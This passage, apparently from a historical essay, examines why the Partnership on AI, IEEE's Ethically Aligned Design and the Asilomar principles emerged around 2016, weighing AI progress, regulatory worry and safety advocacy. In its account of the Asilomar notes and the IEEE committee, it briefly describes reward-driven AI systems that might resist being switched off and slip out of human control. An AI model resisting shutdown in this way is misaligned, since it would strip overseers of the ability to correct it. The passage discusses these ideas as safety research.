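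Horvitz's historical examples also help separate the two versions. Deep Blue's win in 1997 was a comparable public shock, but no industry partnership on AI ethics followed. Widespread use was not enough either. The US Postal Service began using machine vision to read handwritten addresses in the 1990s, and by 2016 its machines were sorting more than 25 billion letters a year while attracting little notice. An error by a driving system can kill someone rather than just delay a letter. The gradual version is therefore most convincing as a claim about AI's spread into decisions with serious consequences, not just about the number of products.

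For FLI, expected advances mattered at least as much as those already achieved. The Asilomar organisers wrote in January 2017 that "a major change is coming, over unknown timescales", in a passage FLI reprinted in its newsletter. *Why tech giants are forming an AI coalition*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes Jaan Tallinn comparing advanced AI to a rocket in 2015. He said the first task is to accelerate, but once the rocket picks up speed someone also has to think about steering. On this view, the progress of 2016 was mainly evidence about more powerful systems to come. Horvitz's points about existing products did not by themselves establish a need for principles on superintelligence.

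### Why principles, and why in 2016

Progress in AI can explain why people thought something had to be done, but not why they chose voluntary principles. In an open letter that the Future of Life Institute (FLI, 2015) publicised, leading AI researchers argued that rapid progress made it timely to study how to make AI robust and beneficial. FLI responded with research grants, but two years later it gave much the same reason for holding a conference that adopted principles.

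Many of the harms Horvitz described were also technical problems. Researchers can look for ways to detect bias in data or explain a network's output without first agreeing on a list of values. Horvitz told the Senate about safety work already under way, including mathematical proofs that a system will stay within set limits and monitors that check it while it runs. He also wanted more public money for research. The Partnership planned to support research too, so principles and technical work were compatible, but the need for technical work does not explain why organizations also wrote principles.

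Governments could have responded with laws. Horvitz told Xconomy that AI was a collection of technologies with different problems in each setting, and that the Partnership's research might help regulators find the particular uses that needed rules. His argument was reasonable, at least against a general law on AI, because a law written in 2016 to cover both bail decisions and self-driving cars might have suited neither.

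That argument supports learning more before legislating, but it does not show why the companies should lead the learning. In his Senate testimony, Horvitz recommended that governments, industry and civil society develop guidelines together. He said more formal industry standards might come later, provided that they "do not impede innovation". That condition reflects a view about regulation that someone equally impressed by the technology could have rejected.

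Greg Hager, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the Partnership in *World's Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI*, writing that no other industry had taken such a step except for a consortium that funds semiconductor research. He was writing about cooperation between companies and academic researchers, so his claim does not cover every form of self-regulation. US nuclear operators, for example, set up a safety body in 1979, but they did so after the accident at Three Mile Island, not because reactors had suddenly improved. If Hager was even roughly right, rapid technical progress does not usually lead competitors to form a body like the Partnership.

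The timing is also a problem for this view. An inflection that had lasted five to seven years by September 2016 began between 2009 and 2011. In November 2016, Horvitz told the Senate that the change had taken place over the past decade. Around 2009, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, he had organised a study in which AI researchers assessed the likelihood of superintelligence. The study made the front page of the New York Times, but the large technology companies did not form a partnership for another seven years.

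A defender of the gradual version can answer that few of the relevant products existed in 2009. Amazon introduced its Echo speaker in late 2014, and Tesla released Autopilot in October 2015. Researchers also needed time to notice the harms and talk to one another. This delay makes it more likely that the three initiatives would arise in the middle of the decade than at its beginning, but it does not explain why they arose in the ten months from April 2016 to January 2017.

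Horvitz's diagnosis also fits many other years. In April 2018 the Partnership's executive director told Congress that AI was at "a critical juncture" (Lyons, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, 2018). A later interview with Horvitz, Pioneers of AI's *Flourishing in the age of AI*, has a section headed "Why this moment marks a true inflection point for AI". In February 2026 he argued that people would not fully understand AI's effects on society for decades (The Stanford Daily, *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence*, 2026). He may have been right each time, but if knowledge of the effects has lagged behind the technology for more than fifteen years, the lag alone cannot explain why three groups acted in one of those years.

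Progress in AI was a common background for all three groups, but each needed a further motive, and the motives differed. A shared interest among competitors could lead Amazon and Google to cooperate, but IEEE and FLI had no AI products to protect. IEEE had a professional reason to act because its members included engineers who built AI systems, while FLI was concerned about future systems.

### Progress as a precondition

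The best reply to these objections is that the other explanations also depend on technical progress. Few people would worry about losing their jobs to machines that could not understand speech or recognise a face, and legislators would have little to regulate. If the field had been stagnant, safety advocates would have found it harder to interest leading researchers in the dangers of powerful AI. Technology companies had long promised more than AI could deliver, as the Benton Institute's *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* noted in September 2016, but rapid advances in areas such as speech and self-driving cars had made their promises more credible.

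This reply makes advances in AI part of any good account of 2016, but less useful for choosing between the three explanations, because all three depend on them. This view can compete with the other two only if the people building AI acted mainly because of what they had learned from their own work, and would have done so without outside pressure.

Some testimony supports that stronger claim. Guruduth Banavar of IBM told KPBS that the companies' researchers had been discussing the subject informally "for many years". Horvitz said in Hager's article that the Partnership grew out of early discussions among colleagues, and Lyons told Congress that it began with leading technologists' shared understanding that AI needed best practices. However, all three worked for the Partnership or its founding companies, and foresight is a more flattering motive than fear of regulation. Their accounts make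 it likely that researchers cared about these questions before the launch, but not that this concern persuaded their employers to pay for an organisation in 2016.

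## The view that public worry and the threat of regulation prompted them

Worry about regulation could explain why competing companies paid for a joint organisation and why they published principles instead of just funding research. Progress in AI does not explain either choice. A badly written law would have affected all of the companies, so they had a reason to act together. Principles were cheap, quick to write and easy for the public to understand. If the principles made people trust AI companies more, legislators would feel less pressure to intervene.

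### Reports from September 2016

John Markoff of The New York Times reported on the companies' talks on 1 September 2016, four weeks before the launch, in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that one main concern in the industry was that regulators would make rules for its AI work. The companies were therefore trying to design a "self-policing organization", though it was unclear how it would function. A person briefed by the organisers told him that their model was the Global Network Initiative, in which companies and nongovernmental organisations work on privacy and freedom of expression.

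Markoff also had four anonymous sources who were helping to create the partnership, but he cited them only for its basic intention, to make sure that AI research benefits people. He did not attribute the sentence about regulators to anyone, so it is the judgement of a reporter with good access rather than an admission by the companies.

On the same day, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University project funded by Eric Horvitz, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. The panel that wrote it included Greg Hager and Erik Brynjolfsson, who later helped to organise Asilomar. Stone, Brooks and colleagues opposed regulating AI in general, partly for Horvitz's reason that its problems differ between settings and partly because AI has no clear definition. Their closing section, *Guidelines for the Future*, called pressure for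 more and tougher regulation "inevitable" and warned that scare-mongering could turn people against useful technology.

The panel still saw a role for law. It cited a study of privacy regulation by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who became one of the Partnership's independent directors. The study found that detailed rules in Spain and France had led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. In the United States and Germany, which had combined broader goals with strict transparency requirements and real enforcement, companies had hired professional privacy staff and worked with outsiders. AI100 recommended an approach to AI similar to the American and German one. The Partnership's tenets set broad goals but do not provide for enforcement.

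Reporters described similar motives at the launch. The New York Times article *Protecting Humans and Jobs From Robots Is 5 Tech Giants' Goal* (2016) presented the Partnership as an effort to ease public fears and "perhaps ease corporate anxiety" about regulation. Parloff also thought the Partnership aimed partly to defuse public concern. He considered the fear of losing jobs rational and the fear of robots ruling the earth irrational, or at least premature.

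Horvitz told The Verge that exaggerated talk of AI's dangers had become an "echo chamber of anxiety", and that this was one factor in the decision to form the group (Statt, *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI*). The description of possible regulation as "looming" was Statt's own, so the evidence that the founders wanted to calm the public is stronger than the evidence that they wanted to prevent regulation.

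The founders also denied that they were creating a self-policing body. When reporters pressed them, Mustafa Suleyman said the companies had come together to learn from one another and to be open about what was going badly. Horvitz said government bodies could take part. These answers are some evidence against the idea that the companies wanted a substitute for regulation, because a group that cannot discipline its members is a poor substitute. However, such a group was also less of a burden on the companies, and it could still give legislators a reason to wait.

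### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

Horvitz had data on public attitudes to AI from a study of how The New York Times covered the subject between January 1986 and the middle of 2016. He had done the study with Ethan Fast, a doctoral student at Stanford. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than three million articles and extracted the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", over 8,000 in all. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its relevance and its optimism or pessimism on five-point scales, and marked any specific hopes or concerns, such as better healthcare or the loss of jobs.

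Fast and Horvitz then grouped the paragraphs by article and calculated what share of each year's articles discussed AI. The share was lowest in 1995 and rose sharply from late 2009. They could not identify the cause, but they noted that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about Horvitz's 2009 study of AI's long-term future.

Over the thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, but several worries became more common. The share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from its 1980s level. Concerns about jobs and about machines lacking ethics rose sharply in the last few years of the study. Hopes for AI in healthcare also grew.

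A company could find these results alarming even though most coverage was favourable. If the number of articles about AI grows fivefold and the pessimistic share stays at a quarter, readers see five times as many pessimistic articles. Fast and Horvitz wrote that public concerns "can translate into regulatory activity with potentially serious repercussions". Their paper appeared in the month the Partnership launched, so Horvitz, one of its interim co-chairs, had measured public worry and considered that it might lead to regulation.

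The figures for particular worries are less certain than those for overall coverage. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average. The researchers counted a concern if one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong, but requiring two workers to agree would have missed about 40% of the real cases.

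A newspaper's coverage also reflects what its editors choose to print. To see whether the trend extended further, Fast and Horvitz trained a program to find worries about loss of control in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise. They also cited recent polls in which optimism exceeded pessimism, but many people worried about jobs or threats to humanity. So the public did worry about AI by 2016, but hostility to it was not the prevailing mood.

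### IEEE and FLI

The explanation fits IEEE only in part. Konstantinos Karachalios, writing for IEEE Standards University, mentioned fear in both of his reasons for the initiative. Newman, another senior staff member, gave the same two reasons almost word for word in a 2017 presentation, *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, so they were IEEE's official position.

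But IEEE also wanted to get beyond uncritical admiration of the technology, an unlikely aim for a campaign to reassure people. Neither man mentioned avoiding regulation, and IEEE had little reason to avoid it, because a standards body becomes more important when the law requires companies to follow a technical standard.

The organisers from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that Asilomar took place against "a backdrop of growing interest from wider society". Interest is not the same as fear, and they did not say that they wanted to calm anyone. The case against FLI rests mainly on the event it imitated, the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. Stilgoe notes that US policymakers had threatened to regulate the research before that meeting. Blue and Hogan report that scientists came to regard the meeting as a success partly because it helped them avoid strict regulation.

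Blue and Hogan also argue that much of the 2017 programme dealt with whether to permit innovation, how to get around regulation and the inevitability of superintelligence. But the session description they quote on law is about how to update legal systems and international treaties to "keep pace with AI", which sounds more like seeking new rules than avoiding them.

### Ochigame's argument

Rodrigo Ochigame's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019) makes the fullest argument that companies promoted ethics to avoid regulation. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Joichi Ito's AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. Ito directed the lab, which was a member of the Partnership. He resigned in 2019 after the press revealed his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Ochigame then decided to describe what the group had been doing.

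The argument starts from three ways in which a government can treat a technology:

1. It can pass no law, so that ethical principles and responsible practices remain voluntary.
2. It can pass moderate rules that encourage or require technical changes without reducing profits much.
3. It can pass restrictive rules that limit or ban the technology's use.

In Ochigame's view, companies tend to accept voluntary principles or moderate rules and to oppose restrictions. Large companies may even prefer moderate rules to none, because they can afford compliance specialists more easily than small competitors can.

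The language of "ethical AI" helps companies by changing the question. Suppose a city is debating whether its police should use facial recognition, and the software makes more mistakes with darker-skinned faces. If people see the problem as bias, the company can improve the software and keep selling it. But someone who objects to the police tracking people in public would still object if the software tracked everyone equally well. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, banned the technology, while Microsoft lobbied in Washington state and elsewhere for milder laws with requirements such as tests for bias.

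Ochigame argues that universities make this position more respectable. Ito helped run a $27 million fund for AI ethics at MIT and Harvard, and the fund's first director had led Google's public policy on AI. When companies announced their own ethics programmes, they often cited research the fund had supported. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had made a similar charge that April, accusing technology companies of funding ethics research to stall regulation, as Times Higher Education reported in *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019).

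Ochigame also described a private meeting in January 2019 at which Ito and Suleyman discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing". Both men said their original intentions had been nobler. In a message before the meeting, Ito wrote that Suleyman had meant the Partnership to be "much more substantive", and that it was following the usual path of such organisations. Neither man responded to The Intercept's requests for comment.

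This is striking evidence of what two insiders thought of the field by 2019, but it does not show that the Partnership began as whitewash. They said their own intentions had been good. That claim deserves some scepticism, because people rarely admit to having had bad intentions from the start, but this is no reason to infer that their intentions were bad.

Ochigame saw internal messages and attended the meeting, but was also a party to the dispute. In December 2018 Ochigame urged Ito to leave the Partnership over its position on a California bail law, and had volunteered for a group that campaigns to abolish prisons. Ochigame's 14 months at the Media Lab began in about June 2018, almost two years after the Partnership's launch.

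Most of Ochigame's examples are equally late. The controversies include Facebook's data breach, Google's work for the Pentagon and Amazon's sale of facial recognition to the police, all of which became public between March and May 2018. Companies published many of their principles and bias-checking tools the same year, but Microsoft issued its principles in January, before any of these controversies.

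A much earlier example involves Cynthia Dwork, the lead author of a 2012 paper that helped establish research on algorithmic fairness. Dwork had long worried about discriminatory advertising, but by Ochigame's account, which draws on an interview with her, Microsoft's managers encouraged the research because the company was building a new advertising system and wanted a service "free of regulatory problems". So regulation was already influencing ethics research at Microsoft, a future founder of the Partnership. But a company that changes a product to comply with the law is doing what the legislators wanted, which is different from using ethics to prevent a law.

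Ochigame's scheme is also hard to test against corporate behaviour, because it fits a company that opposes all regulation as well as one that supports moderate regulation. Only a company's support for a serious restriction on its own products would count against it.

### Secret meetings and missing choices

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about the harm that algorithms can do, objected to the companies' talks two days after Markoff revealed them. In *Tech industry self-regulates AI ethics in secret meetings*, a post on her blog mathbabe, she complained that outsiders could not learn how the insiders judged benefit and harm, or whom they thought AI might hurt. She wanted a public discussion. The Partnership later named its representatives and appointed independent directors, which partly met her objection, but the five companies had written the tenets by then.

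In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), Greene, Hoffmann and Stark looked for the assumptions behind seven public statements on ethical AI, including the Partnership's. Greene labelled passages by theme, and Hoffmann and Stark reviewed the themes and looked for differences between the statements. They found that in the Partnership's texts, experts make the decisions about AI, while the public mainly receives education and answers surveys. The seven statements treat system design as an ethical matter but do not examine business decisions in the same way.

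Greene and colleagues also found that none of the statements presents "not building" a system as a real alternative to building it better, which supports Ochigame's claim that talk of ethics leaves out restrictions. But they acknowledge that they could not see how the organisations had made their decisions, so their analysis cannot establish a motive. Their sample also contains some evidence against a purely commercial motive. Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital-rights group that later resigned from the Partnership, had no products to protect, yet the Toronto Declaration they helped to draft did not demand a ban either. Although it came closest to offering "not building" as an alternative, it said only that companies "should consider" not deploying a system if its risks are too high.

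### The same charge against AI safety

Later critics have applied Ochigame's argument to AI safety. Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies use protective technologies to avoid existing laws and to influence future ones. For example, Google and Mastercard agreed in 2018 to use encrypted data to match online advertisements with purchases in shops. The encryption protected customers' identities but also supported an argument that privacy law did not apply to the data.

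Yew and Judge's main example of influence over future law is testing AI models for dangerous abilities. Companies promise to add safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, and they describe the tests as rigorous enough to show when that happens. When discussing regulation, they have also called the science of testing "nascent". Anthropic did so in its 2024 response to a California AI safety bill, and gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge think the two claims together favour voluntary commitments, because companies present the science as good enough for their own promises but too immature for binding law.

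Both claims can be true. A company can revise a flawed test within weeks, while a legislature may take years to amend a statute. Yew and Judge say that a safety technique can protect people and serve a company's legal interests at the same time, not that such techniques fail. The Stanford panel had used a similar argument in 2016 when it opposed general regulation because AI lacked a clear definition. The resemblance shows that uncertainty has remained a convenient argument for companies, but it is weak evidence of what the Partnership's founders intended.

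### Replies

One objection to this explanation is that there was no AI law for the companies to stop. Congress was not close to passing a general law on AI in 2016, and Markoff, Statt and Parloff did not name a bill. The US government was still mainly studying the subject. The American Spectator's *Artificial Intelligence Is Here* reported that a White House science council had recommended a study of automation and the economy. The European Union had adopted a binding data-protection law in April 2016, but it was too late for companies to prevent that law by writing principles.

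However, companies can worry about regulation before anyone proposes a bill. Legislators are easier to influence before they have committed to a text, and the Stanford panel expected pressure for regulation. This answers the objection but makes the explanation less precise, because companies responding to laws that might be years away could just as well have acted in 2014 or 2018.

Defenders of the Partnership can also point to the outsiders on its board. Horvitz said in the MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* that the founders wanted "a deep sense of a democratic process", with a balance between civil society, industry, universities and philanthropy. A company that wanted only good publicity would have taken a risk by giving a vote to the American Civil Liberties Union, which often criticises technology companies. One of Ochigame's colleagues argued that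 such organisations lent the Partnership legitimacy but had no power in it. That was an exaggeration, because the independent directors held half the votes and could block the Partnership's work, though they had no control over the companies' products.

The best reply to this view is that people can fear bad rules and still be really concerned about AI. Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told Congress in 2018 that a gulf between AI developers and the people affected by AI would "both limit progress and cause harm". Horvitz had studied AI's social effects since at least 2009, when regulation was a remote prospect, and he also thought that public anxiety was exaggerated. Someone in that position could sincerely want better practices and also hope that they would make harsh laws unnecessary. The events of 2016 did not test what such a person would do when the two aims conflict.

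### Which pressures existed by 2016

Accounts of this period often group public worry, expected regulation and pressure from employees or activists together, but they arose at different times. The newspaper data show that public worry had been growing for several years before the launches. It is the best supported explanation of the three because Horvitz and IEEE's staff both named it as a reason for acting.

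Regulation was mostly still an expectation, but there was good reason to expect it. Greene and colleagues describe a series of White House reports between 2014 and 2016 that treated discrimination by automated systems as a civil-rights issue. US vehicle safety regulators had said that the software in Google's self-driving car could count as its driver under federal law, according to a 2016 article quoted by Fast and Horvitz. Officials were therefore already applying existing law to particular uses of AI, although no general AI law was in prospect.

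Critics such as O'Neil were also speaking out in 2016, but Ochigame gives no example of organised protest by technology workers before 2018. That year, thousands of them signed petitions and joined protests against contracts with the military, the police and immigration authorities. Their campaign may help explain why so many companies announced principles and ethics tools in 2018, but it came too late to prompt the Partnership, the IEEE initiative or Asilomar.

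## The view that AI safety advocates brought them about

Unlike the employees who protested in 2018, safety advocates had organised well before the three initiatives began. By 2016 they had research groups in Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, several wealthy donors and personal contacts at leading AI companies. They clearly brought about the Asilomar principles. Their influence on the Partnership on AI is harder to establish, because it would have depended on what a few founders believed and whom they knew. They wrote part of the IEEE text, but this is not evidence that they started the initiative.

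### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute held its first conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The institute lists eleven members of the scientific organising committee, including DeepMind's three founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Peter Norvig of Google. These five, nearly half the committee, worked for two of the companies that later founded the Partnership.

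After an overview, the participants spent three hours each on the economy, human-level AI, an "intelligence explosion", and law and ethics. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems until they far surpass people. Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and the computer scientist Bart Selman spoke in the session on this topic, and Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky were on the panel.

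Shortly afterwards FLI published its open letter on AI research. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote the first draft, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Bostrom directed and where Dewey worked. Horvitz and DeepMind's founders were among the first 70 or so scientists to sign, as reported in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). (CSER is the Cambridge centre that had helped to fund the conference.)

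The signatories agreed that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An engineer worried about a car's vision system could accept that as easily as a philosopher worried about superintelligence. The attached research priorities also covered law, ethics and economics. Signing therefore showed support for more research, but not a belief that AI might cause a catastrophe.

Musk announced his $10 million gift within days, citing the signatures as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important" (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). He was already an adviser to CSER and probably needed little persuading, but the letter let him present his gift as support for the field's own view. Fortune (2015) reported that by July, 37 research groups had received shares of $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. That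 is an average of about $190,000 each.

Researchers with these grants met at the workshop that opened the Asilomar conference two years later. Four of the conference's five sponsors had by then supported AI safety work. Musk and Open Philanthropy had paid for the grants, Tallinn had helped fund the Puerto Rico meeting, and the Future of Humanity Institute had a fellowship named after Alexander Tamas. FLI compiled the first draft of the principles, and the executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk said the centre's researchers and advisers had helped to "develop and agree them".

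The Asilomar principles probably would not have come about without these people. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review*, the Puerto Rico meeting also inspired an open letter on AI's economic effects, led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who had helped to organise the meeting.

### Making the subject respectable

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, attended Asilomar and published *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* on Slate Star Codex the following month. He called the conference partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". The audience responded especially well to a talk that called for an end to the taboo on such research. The speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who hid his AI safety work from his professor and later learned that the professor had been hiding the same kind of work.

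Alexander thought the programme helped break this taboo. The organisers scheduled several days on familiar subjects such as autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and unemployment, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. Researchers who feared looking foolish could tell their friends they had come for the other sessions. Once there, they heard eminent colleagues call for safety research, saw the audience applaud, and then heard about the grants people had received for it.

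This can change behaviour without changing anyone's opinion of the risk. If many researchers privately think safety research is worthwhile, but each expects the others to laugh at it, none will propose a project. If they all applaud the idea in the same room, each learns that the others approve and that everyone else has learned this too. Alexander joked that the conference could create this impression of agreement whether or not people actually agreed.

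He was sympathetic to the cause, and he inferred the strategy from the programme instead of learning it from the organisers. The Puerto Rico programme somewhat supports his reading, since it also placed the session on an intelligence explosion between sessions on jobs and law. But anyone planning a broad conference on the future of AI might have chosen the same subjects.

Alexander was less impressed by the principles, most of which he called "generic platitudes", and found it funny to watch brilliant people debate them over lunch. A Harvard professor led a calm discussion at his table, but friends elsewhere told him that some participants rolled their eyes and others became very emotional. If he was right about the platitudes, the advocates may have gained more from the meeting than from the principles. Only five of the 23 principles deal specifically with AI far more powerful than the systems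 of 2017.

The notes also explain why the advocates wanted to act before such systems existed. A system that learns from rewards usually tries to get as much reward as possible, and may resist being switched off because that would end the rewards. Some researchers at Asilomar discussed a system that treats rewards as imperfect evidence of what people want. It would have reason to let someone switch it off, because that person may understand human values better than it does. The technical people Alexander heard thought the idea was feasible, but only if researchers rebuilt this branch of machine learning from the ground up. Alexander considered this a perfect example of Bostrom's argument that safety work has to start early.

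### Horvitz's study of 2008–2009

For the Partnership, the advocates' case begins with Horvitz's earlier study for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose panel he chaired with Selman. According to AAAI, the panel's task included considering the value of guidelines for research and of policies to constrain autonomous systems. Horvitz, who later co-founded the Partnership, was therefore thinking about guidelines seven years before it launched.

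The panel did not share the advocates' fears, however. One of its three groups examined long-term concerns, and the other two covered shorter-term problems and questions of ethics and law. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The long-term group suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, but it saw value in research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave.

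The panel also met at Asilomar, in February 2009, and chose the place partly for its association with the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. Horvitz and Selman stressed that the biologists had faced an urgent problem and had recently paused some of their research, whereas AI scientists in 2009 openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the urgency about AI came from non-experts, and the chairs mentioned a book and a forthcoming film about the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence would transform the world beyond recognition. Outsiders' predictions may have helped to prompt the study, but the panel responded mainly by reassuring people, which fits the explanation based on public worry at least as well as the one based on safety advocates.

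Five years later, Horvitz (2014) discussed the subject at greater length in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, his proposal for the Stanford study that produced the AI100 report. He listed 18 topics for the project, including "Loss of control of AI systems", and asked what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence and make one less likely. But he also wrote that delays in using AI would probably continue to do more harm than the dangers some people feared, and that anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted".

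Selman described a larger change of opinion in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for the Puerto Rico conference. He recalled that AI researchers in 2009 had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist, but five years later a good fraction of them had changed their minds. He attributed the change mainly to progress in machine perception. Researchers had spent decades developing methods for planning and reasoning, assuming that something else would supply a description of the world. Now that machines were starting to see and hear, those methods could be used.

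This counts against the view that the advocates persuaded the field. Yudkowsky and Stephen Omohundro had published important arguments about dangerous AI by 2008, and the 2009 panel reviewed earlier writing on an intelligence explosion without becoming much more worried. If Selman was right, the arguments became persuasive only when the technology improved. The advocates can reply that newly worried researchers still needed somewhere to discuss what to do, and that FLI provided it.

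### DeepMind and its ethics board

DeepMind's founders were closer to the advocates. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman wrote in *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015) that they had long argued that AI safety and ethics were important. Tallinn had been an early investor in DeepMind.

In January 2017 Tallinn told The Guardian that Google's 2014 offer for DeepMind had not been the best financially. He said DeepMind chose Google partly because it promised a neutral ethics and safety board to oversee the company's work, but acknowledged that he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations. If his account is true, the founders gave up money for oversight, which is better evidence of their concern than anything they wrote.

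The board had little visible effect. Hassabis said in January 2016 that DeepMind had convened it, but that its main purpose so far was to educate its members. A year later the company still refused to name them. When the Partnership launched, Suleyman said it would complement the board rather than replace it. The two could have served different purposes, because a board inside one company has no authority over that company's competitors.

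Suleyman did not publicly present catastrophe as the problem to solve. In June 2015, according to Business Insider's *Google*, he called existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". He described AI as a tool that people control, like a washing machine or a tractor. He had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference only five months earlier, so he may have been choosing his words to calm a public audience. He may also have cared mainly about the ethics of existing systems, which the conference also covered.

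Whether DeepMind's example supports this explanation therefore depends on who counts as a safety advocate. If the term includes every AI developer who took safety seriously, it covers the co-chairs, Suleyman and Horvitz, and advocates founded the Partnership almost by definition. If it means people who warned that AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, Legg and Tallinn are much better examples than either co-chair.

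### What the companies were discussing

John Markoff's New York Times article on the companies' talks is evidence against a large role for the advocates. He wrote that the researchers were discussing "more tangible issues" than the threat to humanity in science fiction, and named jobs, transport and warfare. Markoff drew the contrast with science fiction himself, but he had four sources inside the project and would probably have heard if loss of control had been a main subject.

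Markoff also asked Peter Stone, the lead author of AI100's first report, about the singularity. Stone said that leaving it out had been "a conscious decision not to give credence to this", although Horvitz had proposed loss of control as a topic for AI100. Stone spoke for the Stanford panel and not for the companies, but his answer shows how some leading researchers still regarded the subject four months before Asilomar. It also suggests that the advocates had made the idea prominent enough for experts to reject it deliberately.

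In their launch text, the companies likewise promised research on reliability but did not mention loss of control. A self-driving car that fails to detect a lorry is unreliable, whereas loss of control would mean, for example, that a capable system pursued a goal its operators did not want and prevented them from correcting it. Better testing might help with both problems, and the tenets' phrase "secure constraints" could cover either, but readers would not learn from the text that some people feared loss of control.

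The omission does not show what the founders believed. Companies selling AI had an obvious reason not to announce that it might escape human control, and Horvitz had noticed lawyers examining the wording of the tenets. But the omission is not evidence of the advocates' influence.

FLI welcomed the Partnership the next day under the headline "The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe". Conn noted that Francesca Rossi, IBM's representative, and Bostrom both belonged to FLI's scientific advisory board. The Partnership had asked Bostrom for a comment, which it published on its website. He wrote that it was encouraging to see the industry create a forum on "what it means to be a responsible innovator", and did not mention superintelligence. The founders evidently valued his approval, but that does not show that he helped create the Partnership.

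### Whether the advocates brought the founders together

The advocates' best reply is that they influenced the Partnership through meetings and personal contacts, which a press release would not mention. Horvitz, Suleyman and Rossi, three of the six people who represented the companies at the launch, had all served on the organising committee for FLI's Puerto Rico conference 20 months earlier. The three included both of the Partnership's interim co-chairs. The Partnership grew out of conversations among researchers at competing companies, and FLI had given some of those researchers an occasion to talk.

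That makes some influence plausible, but leading AI researchers also met without FLI as host. Horvitz had brought many of them together for the AAAI study before FLI existed. In January 2016, the year the Partnership launched, Yann LeCun of Facebook and his colleagues at New York University held a symposium on the future of AI. The speakers included John Kelly, a senior vice-president at IBM. Tegmark (2016), in *The future of AI quotes and highlights from today's NYU symposium*, described the participants as "a veritable who's who" of the field and reported that optimism was a recurrent theme.

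LeCun's symposium came a year after Puerto Rico and may have followed its example, as the advocates might argue, but the order of the two events does not show that one led to the other. A founder's account of a particular conversation in Puerto Rico that led to the Partnership would be much stronger evidence. Guruduth Banavar of IBM said only that the companies' researchers had talked informally for many years, which they could have done at FLI's events or at any other scientific conference.

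### Who wrote IEEE's chapter on general intelligence

Safety advocates led the IEEE committee on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. The first draft of Ethically Aligned Design lists the committee's co-chairs as Malo Bourgon, chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Richard Mallah, FLI's director of AI projects. Another member, Carrick Flynn, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

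The other three were Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, Roman Yampolskiy and Selman. The committee cited Christiano's work on controlling advanced AI and Yampolskiy's on confining it in secure environments. All six worked for a safety organisation, had written about AI safety or had spoken about it at an FLI conference. This explains why the chapter drew heavily on the advocates' ideas, such as designing systems that do not resist being shut down.

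Advocates also worked on other parts of the draft. Mallah chaired the committee on autonomous weapons, and the committees he led or co-led produced 15 of the 59 issues. Three of the 16 people on the general principles committee came from CSER, and Tallinn was on the committee about building values into machines.

However, IEEE's list dates from December 2016, eight months after the launch, and anyone could join, so advocates could have had a large influence on a project that other people had started. Raja Chatila, its chair, was a roboticist, and Konstantinos Karachalios explained its purpose in terms of fear, uncritical admiration and innovation, not catastrophe. Without the advocates, IEEE might well have left out superintelligence, but it would still have had reasons to write about privacy, transparency and the training of engineers.

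## Testing the three explanations against dates, people and content

The founders' own statements cannot settle why the three initiatives arose, because people who start an organisation often have several motives and publish the most respectable ones. Dates, funding and wording are better evidence. The table shows what to expect on four points if each explanation is right.

| | Advances in AI | Public worry and expected regulation | AI safety advocates |
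|---|---|---|---|
| When private work began | Just after a striking advance, or gradually as AI products spread | After bad publicity or signs of new rules | After the advocates began recruiting researchers in 2014 and 2015 |
| Who started it and paid | People who build AI, with money from their employers or profession | Companies with the most to lose, probably with lawyers and policy staff | Advocates and their donors |
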